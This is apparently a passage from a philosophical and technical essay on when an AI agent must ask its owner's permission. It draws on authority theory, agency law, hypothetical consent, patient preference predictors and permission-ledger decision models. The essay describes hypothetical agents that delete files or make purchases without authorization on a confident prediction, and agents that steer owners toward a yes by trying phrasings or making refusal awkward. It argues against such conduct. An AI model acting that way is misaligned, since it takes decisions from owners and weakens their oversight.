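The owner may tell the agent to keep the backups when the agent knows that this is a mistake. Whether the agent should obey depends on what gives the owner authority over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes *theoretical* authority, which experts have and which gives people reasons to believe things, from *practical* authority, which is usually thought to give people reasons to act. An agent that is an expert on disks has theoretical authority about them, but the owner is free to ignore its advice. A command from someone with practical authority normally binds people even if they doubt its merits.

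Raz's *service conception* is a theory of when practical authority is legitimate. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- People subject to the authority would act better on the reasons they already have by following its commands than by deciding without them.
- The matter is one where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its commands on the reasons that already apply to the people subject to them.

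Raz's theory of authority applies easily to a skipper who follows a pilot's orders through an unfamiliar harbor. The skipper already wants to avoid the rocks, and the pilot knows where they are. On Raz's theory, the pilot's order replaces some of the reasons the skipper would otherwise have considered, so the skipper shouldn't weigh it as one more opinion.

If an AI agent's only reasons for action come from the owner's interests, and it judges those interests better than the owner does, it would serve them less well by obeying the owner. The first condition then fails, and the owner's commands have no authority over the agent on that subject. The robot in the Off-Switch Game likewise lost its reason to defer once it knew what the human wanted. The condition even seems to support giving the agent authority over the owner, who would do better by following its instructions.

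The second condition limits that conclusion. Raz valued *autonomy*, which includes shaping your own life through your choices, and thought it sometimes gives people a reason to decide for themselves even when they would decide worse. An owner sorting through old family photos might reasonably prefer making a few mistakes to letting software choose. The agent then has a reason to ask even when it is certain of the answer, but the payoffs in the backup example don't include this reason.

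Raz later added a requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about who has legitimate authority, although Kirby finds passages in Raz's work that suggest otherwise. If the requirement holds, an agent that knows better still has no authority over an owner who can't tell that it knows better.

Some critics think the service conception leaves out the relationship between rulers and the people they rule. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz considers consent and community membership as possible sources of that relationship. But Kirby reports that Raz let consent justify authority only in marginal cases, where a government would otherwise fall just short.

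Consent theorists give consent a much larger role, because they think nobody has legitimate authority over people who haven't agreed to it. A similar view of the laptop would start from the owner's right to decide what happens to the files. The agent's superior knowledge would make it a better adviser without giving it any right to decide. It could warn the owner that the backups will fill the disk next week, but it would still have to keep them.

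Other theories ground authority in fair procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a democratic conception on which an assembly has authority, within limits, because it treats every citizen as an equal when it makes law. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) argues that the service conception can't fully explain democratic authority, because that authority doesn't come only from the quality of the results.

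Suppose the members of a housing cooperative vote to keep their records for seven years, and their AI agent can show that three would be enough. The agent can present its evidence before the next vote, but if it deletes the older records now, it overrides a decision in which every member had an equal say. This argument is weaker when the agent works on a laptop with one owner, because there is no vote to override.

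### What an instruction already authorizes

Agency law has long covered people who act on behalf of others and have to judge how far their instructions go. Its rules explain in detail when a step needs separate permission, though they don't apply directly to AI agents in the United States. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot legally be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

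The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines *actual authority* by what the agent reasonably believes. The agent must reasonably believe that the principal wants it to act, and the belief must accord with the principal's *manifestations* to the agent, meaning what the principal has expressed in words or conduct. A strong belief is therefore not enough if it has no connection to anything the principal has communicated. Equally, a reasonable belief can be enough even if the principal meant something else. In the backup example, authority and the owner's wishes can come apart in both directions:

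| | Owner is content to lose the files | Owner is not content |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | The owner said "delete the old backups" and is glad of the space | The owner said "delete the old backups" but was thinking of a different folder |
| **No authority** | The owner's instructions didn't cover backups, but the owner wouldn't have missed them | The owner's instructions didn't cover backups, and the owner needs them |

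From the probability *p*, the agent can infer only which column it is probably in. In the top right cell, the deletion is a mistake, but the agent has authority for it as long as its reading of the instruction was reasonable. In the bottom left, the agent lacks authority to do something the owner would have liked.

The hypothetical agent in Section 1 became certain by reading years of the owner's messages. If the owner wrote those messages to other people, they are not manifestations to the agent. The messages could still help the agent interpret an instruction, because the Restatement lets an agent consider the circumstances it knows about, but the agent needs to have an instruction in the first place.

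Instructions usually authorize more than they mention. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a set of teaching materials, quotes the Restatement's rule that actual authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver hired to take a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf without asking first, and an auctioneer hired to sell someone's figurines may likewise accept bids.

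The rule also has limits. In another of the casebook's examples, a buyer hires an agent to purchase first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied the buyer at school, slips in a clause that would send the buyer's claims about the bullying to arbitration. The agent may sign an ordinary purchase contract but not this one, because signing it would give up the buyer's right to a trial over something unrelated to the books.

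It can be hard to tell what is incidental to an authorized task. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over shingles that roofers ordered, opened and installed for homeowners. The manufacturer had printed contract terms on the packaging. The court held that the roofers' authority to buy and install the shingles included accepting those terms, so the homeowners were bound by a contract they may never have seen. An AI agent that clicks "I agree" while installing a program could bind its principal in much the same way.

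Under these rules, an agent told to "free up space on my laptop" could empty the browser's cache without asking. Clearing temporary files is an ordinary way to free up space, and the owner would probably find a question about it tiresome. Permanently deleting old backups is harder to justify. Many people keep backups in case they need them, so a reasonable agent could doubt that a general request for space covers deleting them.

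The owner's earlier conduct might settle the matter. If the agent deleted old backups last year and the owner knew and did not object, that history supports reading the new instruction the same way. But under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree. If the agent learns that the owner has since become involved in a lawsuit, it should stop relying on last year's practice.

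An agent doesn't need new permission for every step its principal didn't spell out. It can often interpret the instruction it already has, and the question "Am I allowed to?" may be about what that instruction means. It needs to ask for permission when no reasonable reading of the instruction covers the step.

### Approval after the fact

A principal can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes it as a one-sided expression of assent that binds the principal as if the agent had actual authority from the start. Suppose the agent can't free up enough space and buys a year of online storage in the owner's name without permission. If the owner learns of the purchase and decides to keep it, the owner has ratified the contract.

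The owner has to know what they are approving. *4.7 Ratification*, guidance from the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, requires a conscious decision made with full knowledge of the relevant events. DeMott adds that the approval must identify the act. In one case DeMott describes, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had approved the settlement by taking this money, but the court held that taking it didn't clearly amount to ratification.

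Later approval doesn't make an unauthorized act the same as an authorized one. According to DeMott, agents breach a duty to the principal when they exceed their authority, even by accident. A principal may ratify only to avoid a greater loss, such as a damaging dispute with a supplier, so it would be unfair if ratification always excused the agent. Ratification also lets the principal wait before deciding. An owner who finds the storage cheaper elsewhere can refuse to ratify, so an agent that acts first can't count on approval. And if the agent has permanently deleted files, the owner can no longer choose to keep them, even if they forgive the agent.

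### Unauthorized acts that turn out well

A skeptic might accept all this and still think that permission matters only because of its effects. Asking catches mistakes, and it lets owners trust their agents and plan around what the agents will do. On this *instrumental* view, an unauthorized act that causes no error, loses no trust and upsets no plans is not wrong.

Murphy makes a related argument about promises. Two farmers, Bert and Kurt, agree on a Sunday to help with each other's harvests. Later that day, Kurt's nephew offers to help instead, and Kurt calls off the deal before Bert has done any work or passed up another arrangement. Bert is no worse off than he was that morning, and Murphy sees nothing in their dealings that should bind Kurt. By contrast, if a man lowers a rope to someone on a beach as the tide comes in, and that person waits for it instead of running for the cliff path,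 the man mustn't let go, because the other person has relied on him.

Murphy also rejects Raz's argument that people have the power to bind themselves by promising because having it would be desirable. That a power might be good for everyone doesn't show that it exists. The instrumental view would look strong if permission rested only on a similar argument. But Murphy treats consent as part of the right to control what happens to you, so the argument against promises doesn't apply to permission. To apply it to the backups, a skeptic would also have to deny that the owner has a right to decide about the files that is independent of the harm ignoring it would cause.

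Real cases rarely test the instrumental view cleanly. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) imagines an agent that deletes a few promotional emails when its user asked only for suggestions, and argues that the deletion damages the user's trust and sense of control. An instrumentalist can agree, because both harms are effects of the deletion. For a cleaner test, suppose the agent correctly concludes that the owner would be content to lose the backups and deletes them without authority. The owner never has any reason to notice, nobody else learns of it, and the agent would have asked if it had been any less certain.

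An instrumentalist has to say that nothing went wrong. Many people would disagree, just as they would object if a neighbor used a spare key to spend an afternoon in their empty house, even if the neighbor left no trace. They might say that the agent made a decision that was the owner's to make. Murphy discusses a similar idea from the philosophers Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel, who argue that having rights gives people a valuable status even if it doesn't make them safer. Murphy doubts that the value of this status can prove that people have it, but finds it plausible that rights express the status people actually have. The argument then rests on an intuition about what people are owed, which a committed instrumentalist may not share. *Who believes in robust normative powers?* (2026) suggests that neither side can simply win the wider dispute over normative powers, and that the dispute is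 more useful for exposing the assumptions behind each position.

The instrumentalist could reply that agents are often wrong when they feel certain, so it would be best if they all followed a rule of asking. Murphy objects to moral arguments of this kind because showing that everyone would benefit from a rule doesn't show that one person should follow it when doing so achieves nothing. But Murphy accepts such reasoning from legislators, because they can enforce the rules they make. Developers are in a similar position when they decide how thousands of copies of an agent will behave. They can't tell in advance which copies will be justified in their certainty, so they have an instrumental reason to make every copy ask before a permanent deletion that its instructions don't cover.

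## Whether a confidently predicted yes can replace a given one

The instrumental argument for asking relies on agents sometimes being wrong when they feel certain. Suppose instead that an agent has predicted the laptop owner's answers to thousands of questions and got nearly all of them right. It now predicts that the owner would agree to lose the backups. The owner is at the keyboard and could answer in seconds. If the agent deletes the backups without asking, it can appeal only to hypothetical consent.

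### Agreements nobody made

The best-known attack on hypothetical consent comes from political philosophy. John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their own talents, tastes or ambitions would choose two particular principles of justice. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked why this should matter to people who never made the agreement. An actual contract is a reason to hold people to its terms, even if they misjudged their own interests when they signed. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", so it doesn't provide even a weaker reason of the same sort.

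Dworkin imagines poker players discovering mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another, who is about to win, refuses. The first can say, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it before we started." Dworkin thinks this is only a way of pointing out that the proposal is fair. If the second player could show that abandoning the hand was unfair, appealing to an imaginary agreement would add nothing.

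In another example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, not knowing its value, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court that forced a sale at $100 on Wednesday would be unfair, even though the owner would have agreed to that price on Monday. An agent could make a similar mistake if it relied on what the laptop's owner would have agreed to last month.

Unlike the people in these examples, who object now, the laptop's owner would agree today, and Dworkin treats that sort of case differently. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, that helps justify the transfusion even if the man later condemns it. Dworkin says the man "has lost nothing by not being consulted", because he would have consented.

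Taken literally, that reason would also excuse a doctor who correctly predicted a yes and gave an awake patient a transfusion without asking. Few people would accept this. Either the awake patient does lose something, or the unconscious man's inability to answer matters in its own right.

### Nonalienation and sovereignty

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends a limited role for hypothetical consent against two objections. One is that a normative power such as consent has no effect until someone uses it. If you are thirsty, it doesn't help that there would have been water in other circumstances. The other is that hypothetical consent adds no reason beyond the ones the person would have for consenting. An unconscious patient would accept a transfusion because she wants to live, and that wish already seems a good enough reason to treat her.

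Enoch answers the second objection with an analogy from chemistry. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. When any of them would have had the same effect, the substance's solubility can be a better explanation than its particular structure. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, because she obeyed doctors or because she had a philosophy paper to finish. If the transfusion is permissible whatever her reason, it may be permissible because she would have agreed.

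Enoch's answer to the first objection depends on why actual consent matters in a given case. He compares two unconscious patients who will die without a transfusion but would refuse it if they were conscious. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds, and the other is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the patient who fears needles, but finds it more troubling to treat the Christian Scientist. Her religion is part of who she is, while the other patient may see the fear as an obstacle and wish to be rid of it.

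Enoch distinguishes *nonalienation*, the value of living by your own deep commitments, from *sovereignty*, which is having the last say. At dinner, his daughter sometimes holds on to the salt out of concern for his health. If he insists and she still refuses, she overrides a decision that was his to make, though she doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can satisfy a concern for nonalienation, because an action can fit someone's commitments whether or not they have spoken, but sovereignty requires an actual decision. Enoch thinks this is why hypothetical consent can't make sex permissible, and why a dictatorship that suited everyone's values would still be a dictatorship.

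The backups could raise both concerns. If the folder holds letters from a parent who has died, deleting it might go against something central to the owner's life, and an accurate prediction that the owner would say yes can rule that out. But the owner's claim to decide about the files is like the claim to the salt, which no prediction can satisfy.

The agent's defenders could reply that the salt example involves someone who has spoken up. Enoch says only that he should have the last say "at least after" he has insisted, and the owner of the backups hasn't insisted on anything. Perhaps an agent violates sovereignty when it overrides a decision, but not when it acts before one is made. Sex is a clear counterexample, since silence isn't enough to permit it. Files are far less intimate than bodies, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter, but permanent deletion is like sex in that an objection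 afterwards comes too late.

A predicted yes could also make the deletion less wrong without making it permissible. Enoch points out that if boxing is wrong, a punch is still less wrong when the other boxer has agreed to the fight. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes files the owner would gladly have given up does less wrong than one that deletes files the owner wanted.

### When nobody can answer

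*Presumed consent* is consent that other people attribute to someone who can't give or refuse it. In medicine, it comes fairly low in an accepted order of priority. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out that order. A patient who can decide does so. Otherwise, the people deciding should follow wishes the patient expressed earlier, then wishes presumed from the patient's values and past choices, and finally the patient's best interests. When an acute emergency leaves no time to work out presumed wishes, doctors act in the patient's best interests (TUM, *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*).

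Whether the doctor can ask matters because a short delay lets an awake patient decide. If the doctor does nothing while the bleeding man is unconscious, the man dies without having decided anything. Someone else's choice settles the matter either way, so the doctor can at least try to make the choice the man would have made. Enoch similarly thinks sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious.

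The inability can also be brief. In an example Enoch adapts from John Stuart Mill, you are about to step onto an unstable bridge. A bystander sees the danger but doesn't share your language, and an interpreter will take time to arrive. The bystander may be justified in holding you back because you would agree if you understood. That justification weakens once the interpreter is there to explain.

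Suppose the laptop's owner is on a long flight and the disk is about to fill up, which would ruin a recording in progress. The agent has a fair case for presuming consent to move the backups to another drive. It has a much weaker case for deleting them permanently, because moving them deals with the emergency and leaves the owner free to decide later. If the disk has enough room until the owner lands, no emergency justifies moving or deleting them, however sure the agent is that the owner would say yes.

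### Predicting what patients would want

Funer and Hempeler report that a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to make decisions at the time they need key treatment. An *advance directive*, a document in which people state their wishes beforehand, would help, but many people never write one. As Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) observe in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, no directive can give clear instructions for every situation. So a relative or other *surrogate* usually has to make a *substituted judgment*, choosing what the patient would have chosen.

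In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor* to help surrogates. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would probably want. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler saw three possible uses for the estimate. It could inform discussion, serve as a default unless the surrogate objected, or serve as a stronger default that gave way only to compelling evidence about the patient's own values.

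Some critics objected that the model would treat patients as members of demographic groups. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed training a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers. They discuss S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A demographic model might show that most young women like S would refuse it, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it.

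### How accurate the predictions are

Researchers usually test surrogates by asking a healthy person what treatment they would want in an imaginary situation and asking a relative to guess the answer. Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues say surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

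*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first machine-learning predictor of patient preferences. It used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that health records would probably contain, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

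In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and a colleague got a similar result from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. It predicted patients' choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy. In a further experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five of a person's earlier answers to 64% with ten, then leveled off. An early prototype in the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* agreed with participants 86.7% of the time.

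Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, also point to an experiment outside medicine. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an AI agent to imitate each one. The agents' answers to a social survey matched the participants' answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have matched about 68%, not 85%. Since people don't always repeat their own answers, even a perfect record of what someone said two weeks ago can be wrong about what they would say today.

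These predictors are useful compared with a surrogate who is wrong a third of the time, but they fall well short of the near-certain agent on the laptop. Nobody can fully check them on the patients they are meant for, because, as Earp and colleagues explain, those patients can't confirm a prediction, and even those who recover may have changed. An agent's predictions about a laptop owner would be easier to check because the owner can say whether they are right, but that owner can also give or refuse permission.

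### Whether the right answer is enough

Critics object that a predictor can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that a daughter who remembers her father's views on feeding tubes can report them without disrespect, even if she doesn't understand why he held them. Another objection is that patients may care how others work out their wishes, and might hate having a program search their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people choose which data the predictor uses or opt out of the predictor altogether.

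Annoni (2024) objects in *It is not about autonomy* that delivering the right treatment is not the same as respecting a patient's autonomy, which would apply even to a perfect predictor. Annoni still thinks predictors could be worthwhile for other reasons, such as honoring a patient's identity and relieving surrogates of a burden. In a reply that Funer and Hempeler quote, Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. They treat respect for autonomy as a matter of degree and rank a patient's own decision above a good reconstruction of it.

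Funer and Hempeler explain the ranking by citing the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Both a prediction and a directive give doctors evidence of what the patient wanted, but only the directive is an act of deciding, much like an owner's "You may delete it".

The disagreement partly reflects the two values Enoch distinguishes. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, notes that doctors who understand autonomy as sovereignty see prediction as futile, because the patient still doesn't decide anything. They should see a surrogate's judgment as equally futile. Doctors who understand autonomy as authenticity, meaning that treatment fits the patient's own preferences, have more reason to welcome a better prediction.

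None of this supports predicting the wishes of patients who can speak for themselves. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states the ordinary rule that doctors should be guided by the wishes of adults with capacity, and it discusses substituted judgment only for those who have lost capacity. The main argument for predictors is that they may do better than a surrogate's guess, but a patient with capacity doesn't need a surrogate, and neither does an owner who is at the keyboard.

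It also matters what the predictor tries to predict. Earp and colleagues (2026) say that it should look for treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, rather than the decision the patient would actually have made. They wouldn't withhold an intravenous drug just because the patient would have refused it out of a fear of needles. That may be sensible for someone who is unconscious, but an agent with the same aim wouldn't be predicting whether the owner would say yes. It could delete files that the owner would have refused to give up, on the grounds that the refusal was only sentimental.

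### What the owner loses if the prediction is perfect

If the agent always knew exactly what the owner would answer now, even when that answer was a whim, some of the reasons for asking would disappear.

Owners are entitled to refuse for no good reason. An agent that considered only their interests would miss such refusals, but a perfect predictor would foresee them and leave the files alone. Owners would keep a kind of control, because the result would still depend on what they would say, but they would no longer make the decision themselves. If sovereignty requires them to make it, as Enoch thinks, they lose something even when the prediction is perfect. If it doesn't, the only objection to relying on predictions is that they might be wrong.

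Being asked can also change a person's mind. An owner who doesn't care about the backups might see the folder's name in the question and remember that it contains photos from an old phone. A prediction based on the owner's earlier attitude would then be wrong, though a perfect predictor would allow for the effect of asking. If the agent relied on even a perfect prediction instead of asking, the owner would still miss the chance to think about the decision. Few people would regret that with duplicate installers, but it could be a real loss with a parent's letters, since rereading them might matter more to the owner than what happens to them afterwards. Funer and Hempeler likewise regard a patient's deliberation about future care as part of self-determination. If the owner could easily decide either way after thinking about it, nobody can predict the answer with near certainty, so the hardest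 case doesn't arise.

An owner can attach terms to a yes, such as "wait until Friday" or "keep the tax records". An agent that predicted perfectly could foresee these terms and follow them, but it would still choose which question to imagine asking. In a variation on the poker game, Dworkin supposes he was so keen to play that he would have accepted a rule if another player had insisted on it. He can admit this and still count himself lucky that nobody brought it up. An agent could try twenty versions of its request on its model of the owner and act on the one that would get a yes. The owner would notice if the agent actually asked all twenty. Accurate predictions don't prevent the agent from choosing a version this way, because the prediction for each version may be correct.

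Correctly predicting the owner's answer also doesn't inform them that there is a decision to make. Owners can't withdraw a permission they don't know an agent is acting on, or plan around the loss of files they think they still have. The agent can avoid this problem without waiting for an answer. A message such as "I'll delete the 2021 backups tonight unless you tell me not to" lets the owner refuse or set terms, if they read it in time.

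Someone can be happy to say yes and still object to an agent that doesn't ask. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. You would be right to predict a yes, but taking the book would still wrong them. In the backup example, *p* covers only whether the owner is content to lose the files, not whether they are content for the agent to make that decision. The agent could predict this too, and would find that some owners don't mind. Those owners could then object only on grounds of sovereignty, and they might not want to.

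### The case for acting on a prediction

For those owners, a question can be a nuisance with no benefit. Many people delegate a job because they don't want to think about it. Someone who hires a housekeeper doesn't expect a phone call about every carton of sour milk, and a housekeeper who made those calls would show poor judgment rather than respect.

Making decisions can also be a burden for surrogates. Funer and Hempeler quote research in which surrogates reported stress, guilt and doubt about their choices. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it.

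People seem to rely on predicted consent in some everyday situations. Enoch cites Tom Dougherty's example of gently touching a sleeping passenger to wake them at the last stop. Nobody would object, though the sleeping passenger also can't answer. Enoch suggests that in such low-stakes cases hypothetical consent may serve only as evidence that the act is harmless or welcome. An agent that renames a duplicate file, and can restore the name in a second, could use the same defense. Any wrong to the owner is too small to justify an interruption.

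A more ambitious argument is that control over your affairs includes the right to delegate decisions. An owner might tell the agent, "Delete anything you're sure I won't miss." The permission would then cover whichever folders the agent is sure the owner won't miss, and the agent could delete the backups without asking again. Earp and colleagues similarly want people to say in advance whether doctors may use a predictor, which data it may draw on, and how much weight it should have against relatives' views. Patients who agree to this have chosen how others will decide for them.

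This is a good argument for acting on predictions, but the owner has still given a yes, and the agent uses its prediction only to apply that yes to a particular case. If the agent had only predicted that the owner would give such a general permission, it would again be replacing a given yes with a predicted one, with much more at stake than one folder. The owner could also limit the permission, for instance by excluding anything the agent can't restore, and could withdraw it after a bad result.

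The attention each question takes is therefore more a reason to ask broader questions than to ask none. In the medical debate, Earp and colleagues credit Ballantyne and Style with the suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for people to correct and approve while they still can. An agent could likewise list fifty old folders it expects the owner to give up, then ask the owner to correct and approve the list. Using the invented figure of 1 unit of attention per question, a single approval would take 0.02 units per folder.

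## How to put authorization into the decision to ask

A certain agent gains nothing by asking only if the answer leaves its options unchanged, and a yes that grants permission adds one. Let *A* be the set of actions the agent may take now, and *A*(*y*) the set it may take after answer *y*. The formula for pricing a question becomes

net value of asking = Σ *P*(*y*) × [max EU(*a* | *y*) over *A*(*y*)] − [max EU(*a*) over *A*] − *c*

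If no answer changes the set of actions, this formula is the same as the earlier one. If a yes adds an action, the first term can rise even though the agent's beliefs don't change.

When asking uses no resources, the information gained can't by itself lower a rational agent's expected utility, but the question can still do harm because the answer may withdraw permission to act. An agent that already has permission to delete the backups, and knows the owner is content, gets a utility of 10 by deleting them. If it first asks "Are you sure?" and the owner misreads one prompt in ten, its expected utility falls to 9, because a mistaken no withdraws the permission.

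### A ledger beside the beliefs

Tang and colleagues build this into a full decision model. They offer it as a way to analyze agents and do not assume that existing systems compute it.

The model starts with the agent's belief about everything it can't observe directly. That covers the state of the task, the user's goals and preferences, how urgently the user needs help, how easy the user is to interrupt, and the long-term outcomes the user would endorse. In the backup example, the single number *p* represents this whole belief.

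The permission ledger is separate from the belief. It lists the objects, purposes and actions that the user has authorized, and when each authorization expires. The user's willingness to grant permission is a preference, so it belongs in the belief, where it "cannot substitute for actual permission".

After each exchange, the system checks whether the user's reply contains a permission event, meaning consent, a change of scope or a revocation. Only a verified event changes the ledger. Thanks, corrections and a long run of accepted suggestions change only the belief. If an owner has approved forty deletions in a row, the agent has excellent evidence that the owner would approve the forty-first, but it still doesn't have permission to carry it out. The model doesn't specify how the system should verify an event, and a careless check would let guesses back into the ledger as if they were permission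 events.

The ledger determines which actions the user has permitted. Doing nothing is always permitted. A permitted action must then pass a second test, which limits the probability of a severe loss. Suppose the designers count any loss above 50 as severe and tolerate a 5% chance of one. An agent with standing permission to delete old backups still may not delete a folder if it sees an 8% chance that the owner needs it. An agent that doesn't know whether it has authorization may not act on the outside world, but it may still ask for it.

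The total value of asking question *q* is then

*Q*(ask *q*) = E[*r* + γ*V*(new belief, new ledger)]

where the average runs over the possible answers, *r* is the immediate effect of asking, *V* is the value of acting as well as possible afterwards, and γ, a number below 1, gives later results less weight. The answer can matter through the belief, the ledger or both.

A question can also matter through *r* alone, since Tang and colleagues allow for an immediate "politeness, commitment, or relational effect" even when the answer changes nothing. A guest who still asks before opening the fridge, after years of hearing "of course", is being courteous. An agent that already has permission could ask for the same reason. But the annoyance of another prompt can outweigh this benefit, and courtesy doesn't explain why an agent without permission has to wait.

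### The backup example under a hard constraint

Tang and colleagues define "pure value of information" as the combined gain from a new belief and a new ledger, minus the cost of asking. This total includes the gain from authorization, so separating authorization from information takes a further step.

Under a hard constraint, an agent without permission can't delete the backups. If it doesn't ask, the best it can do is leave them alone, which is worth 0. If it asks, the truthful owner says yes with probability *p*, in which case the agent gains 10. Asking is therefore worth 10*p*, before subtracting any drawbacks of asking. For an agent that was already free to delete, the answer would be worth 10*p* − max(0, 100*p* − 90), which is the value of the information. The remaining max(0, 100*p* − 90) is the value of permission to an agent that learned nothing from it.

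| Probability *p* that the owner is content | Value of asking before costs | Part that is information | Part that is authorization | Value minus the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Below *p* = 0.9, permission alone has no value, because the agent would still be too unsure to act on it. Above 0.9, authorization replaces information as the reason to ask. The agent gains more by asking as it becomes surer, so it no longer stops asking above 0.989. It still doesn't ask below *p* = 0.1, where the owner is too unlikely to say yes.

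The split depends on whether information or permission is counted first, except at *p* = 1, where all 10 is authorization either way. An agent that received the information first would gain nothing from it, because it still couldn't delete the files, and permission would then account for all of 10*p*. The table counts permission first so that the information column matches the value of the answer to an agent free to delete.

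The constraint also makes the agent ask even when the owner sometimes makes mistakes. If the owner wrongly refuses one time in ten, an agent that is sure of the action's value and free to act would rather bypass the owner. The constrained agent must ask, and it accepts an average of 9 instead of 10. It would still gain by making a yes more likely, whether with a clearer prompt or one that makes refusal awkward, and the ledger would record either yes as the same permission.

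Authorization is worth 10 only if the agent has no other way to help. If it could get 8 of the 10 by emptying the browser's cache, which it can do without asking, permission to delete the backups instead would add only 2. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend that agents look for such alternatives first. An agent should compare the plans that would do the job well enough, prefer one that needs only permissions it already has, and request broader permissions if it finds none. Without this comparison, it may ask for a permission that its plan requires but the task doesn't.

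### Constraint or penalty

A designer could instead let the agent delete without permission and subtract something when it does. Tang and colleagues reject this, because a large enough benefit would offset the penalty. With a penalty of 5 and *p* = 1, the choices are:

| What the agent does | Asking costs 1 | Asking costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, and deletes after a yes | 9 | −2 |
| Deletes without permission, with the penalty | 5 | 5 |
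| Leaves the files alone | 0 | 0 |

When the cost of asking is 1, both kinds of agent ask. When it is 12, perhaps because the owner is in the middle of a job interview, the penalized agent deletes the files without permission and the constrained agent leaves them alone. An agent that is certain will act without permission whenever the penalty is lower than both the cost of asking and the benefit of the action.

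Raising the penalty to 11 would be enough in this example but not for an action worth 1,000, so the designer has to know in advance the largest benefit an agent will ever believe it has found. *SARC* (2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, gives an example of a rare violation with a high payoff, where no finite penalty can reliably replace a constraint. Making the penalty enormous also causes trouble in training, because it swamps the signal the agent learns from. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) finds that an infinite penalty gives the same best policies as a rule against any chance of violation. Finite penalties correspond to weaker rules that limit the risk.

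The difference is more than a choice of number, because an absolute constraint violates *continuity*, an assumption of expected-utility theory. Under continuity, if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the outcomes, from best to worst, are an authorized deletion, leaving the files alone, and an unauthorized deletion. An agent under an absolute constraint prefers leaving the files alone to every gamble with any chance of an unauthorized deletion, so no gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as leaving them alone. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines whether a single reward signal can express every goal, also finds that constrained problems can violate continuity, along with another standard axiom called independence.

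Like penalties, permissions in the ledger can differ between renaming a file and wiping a disk. Defenders of penalties can fairly object that a flat constraint treats the two alike, but Tang and colleagues propose separate tiers of permission for reading, drafting, reversible changes, outside communication and irreversible commitments. An owner can then be generous with some tiers and strict with others.

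### A robot that asks what it may change

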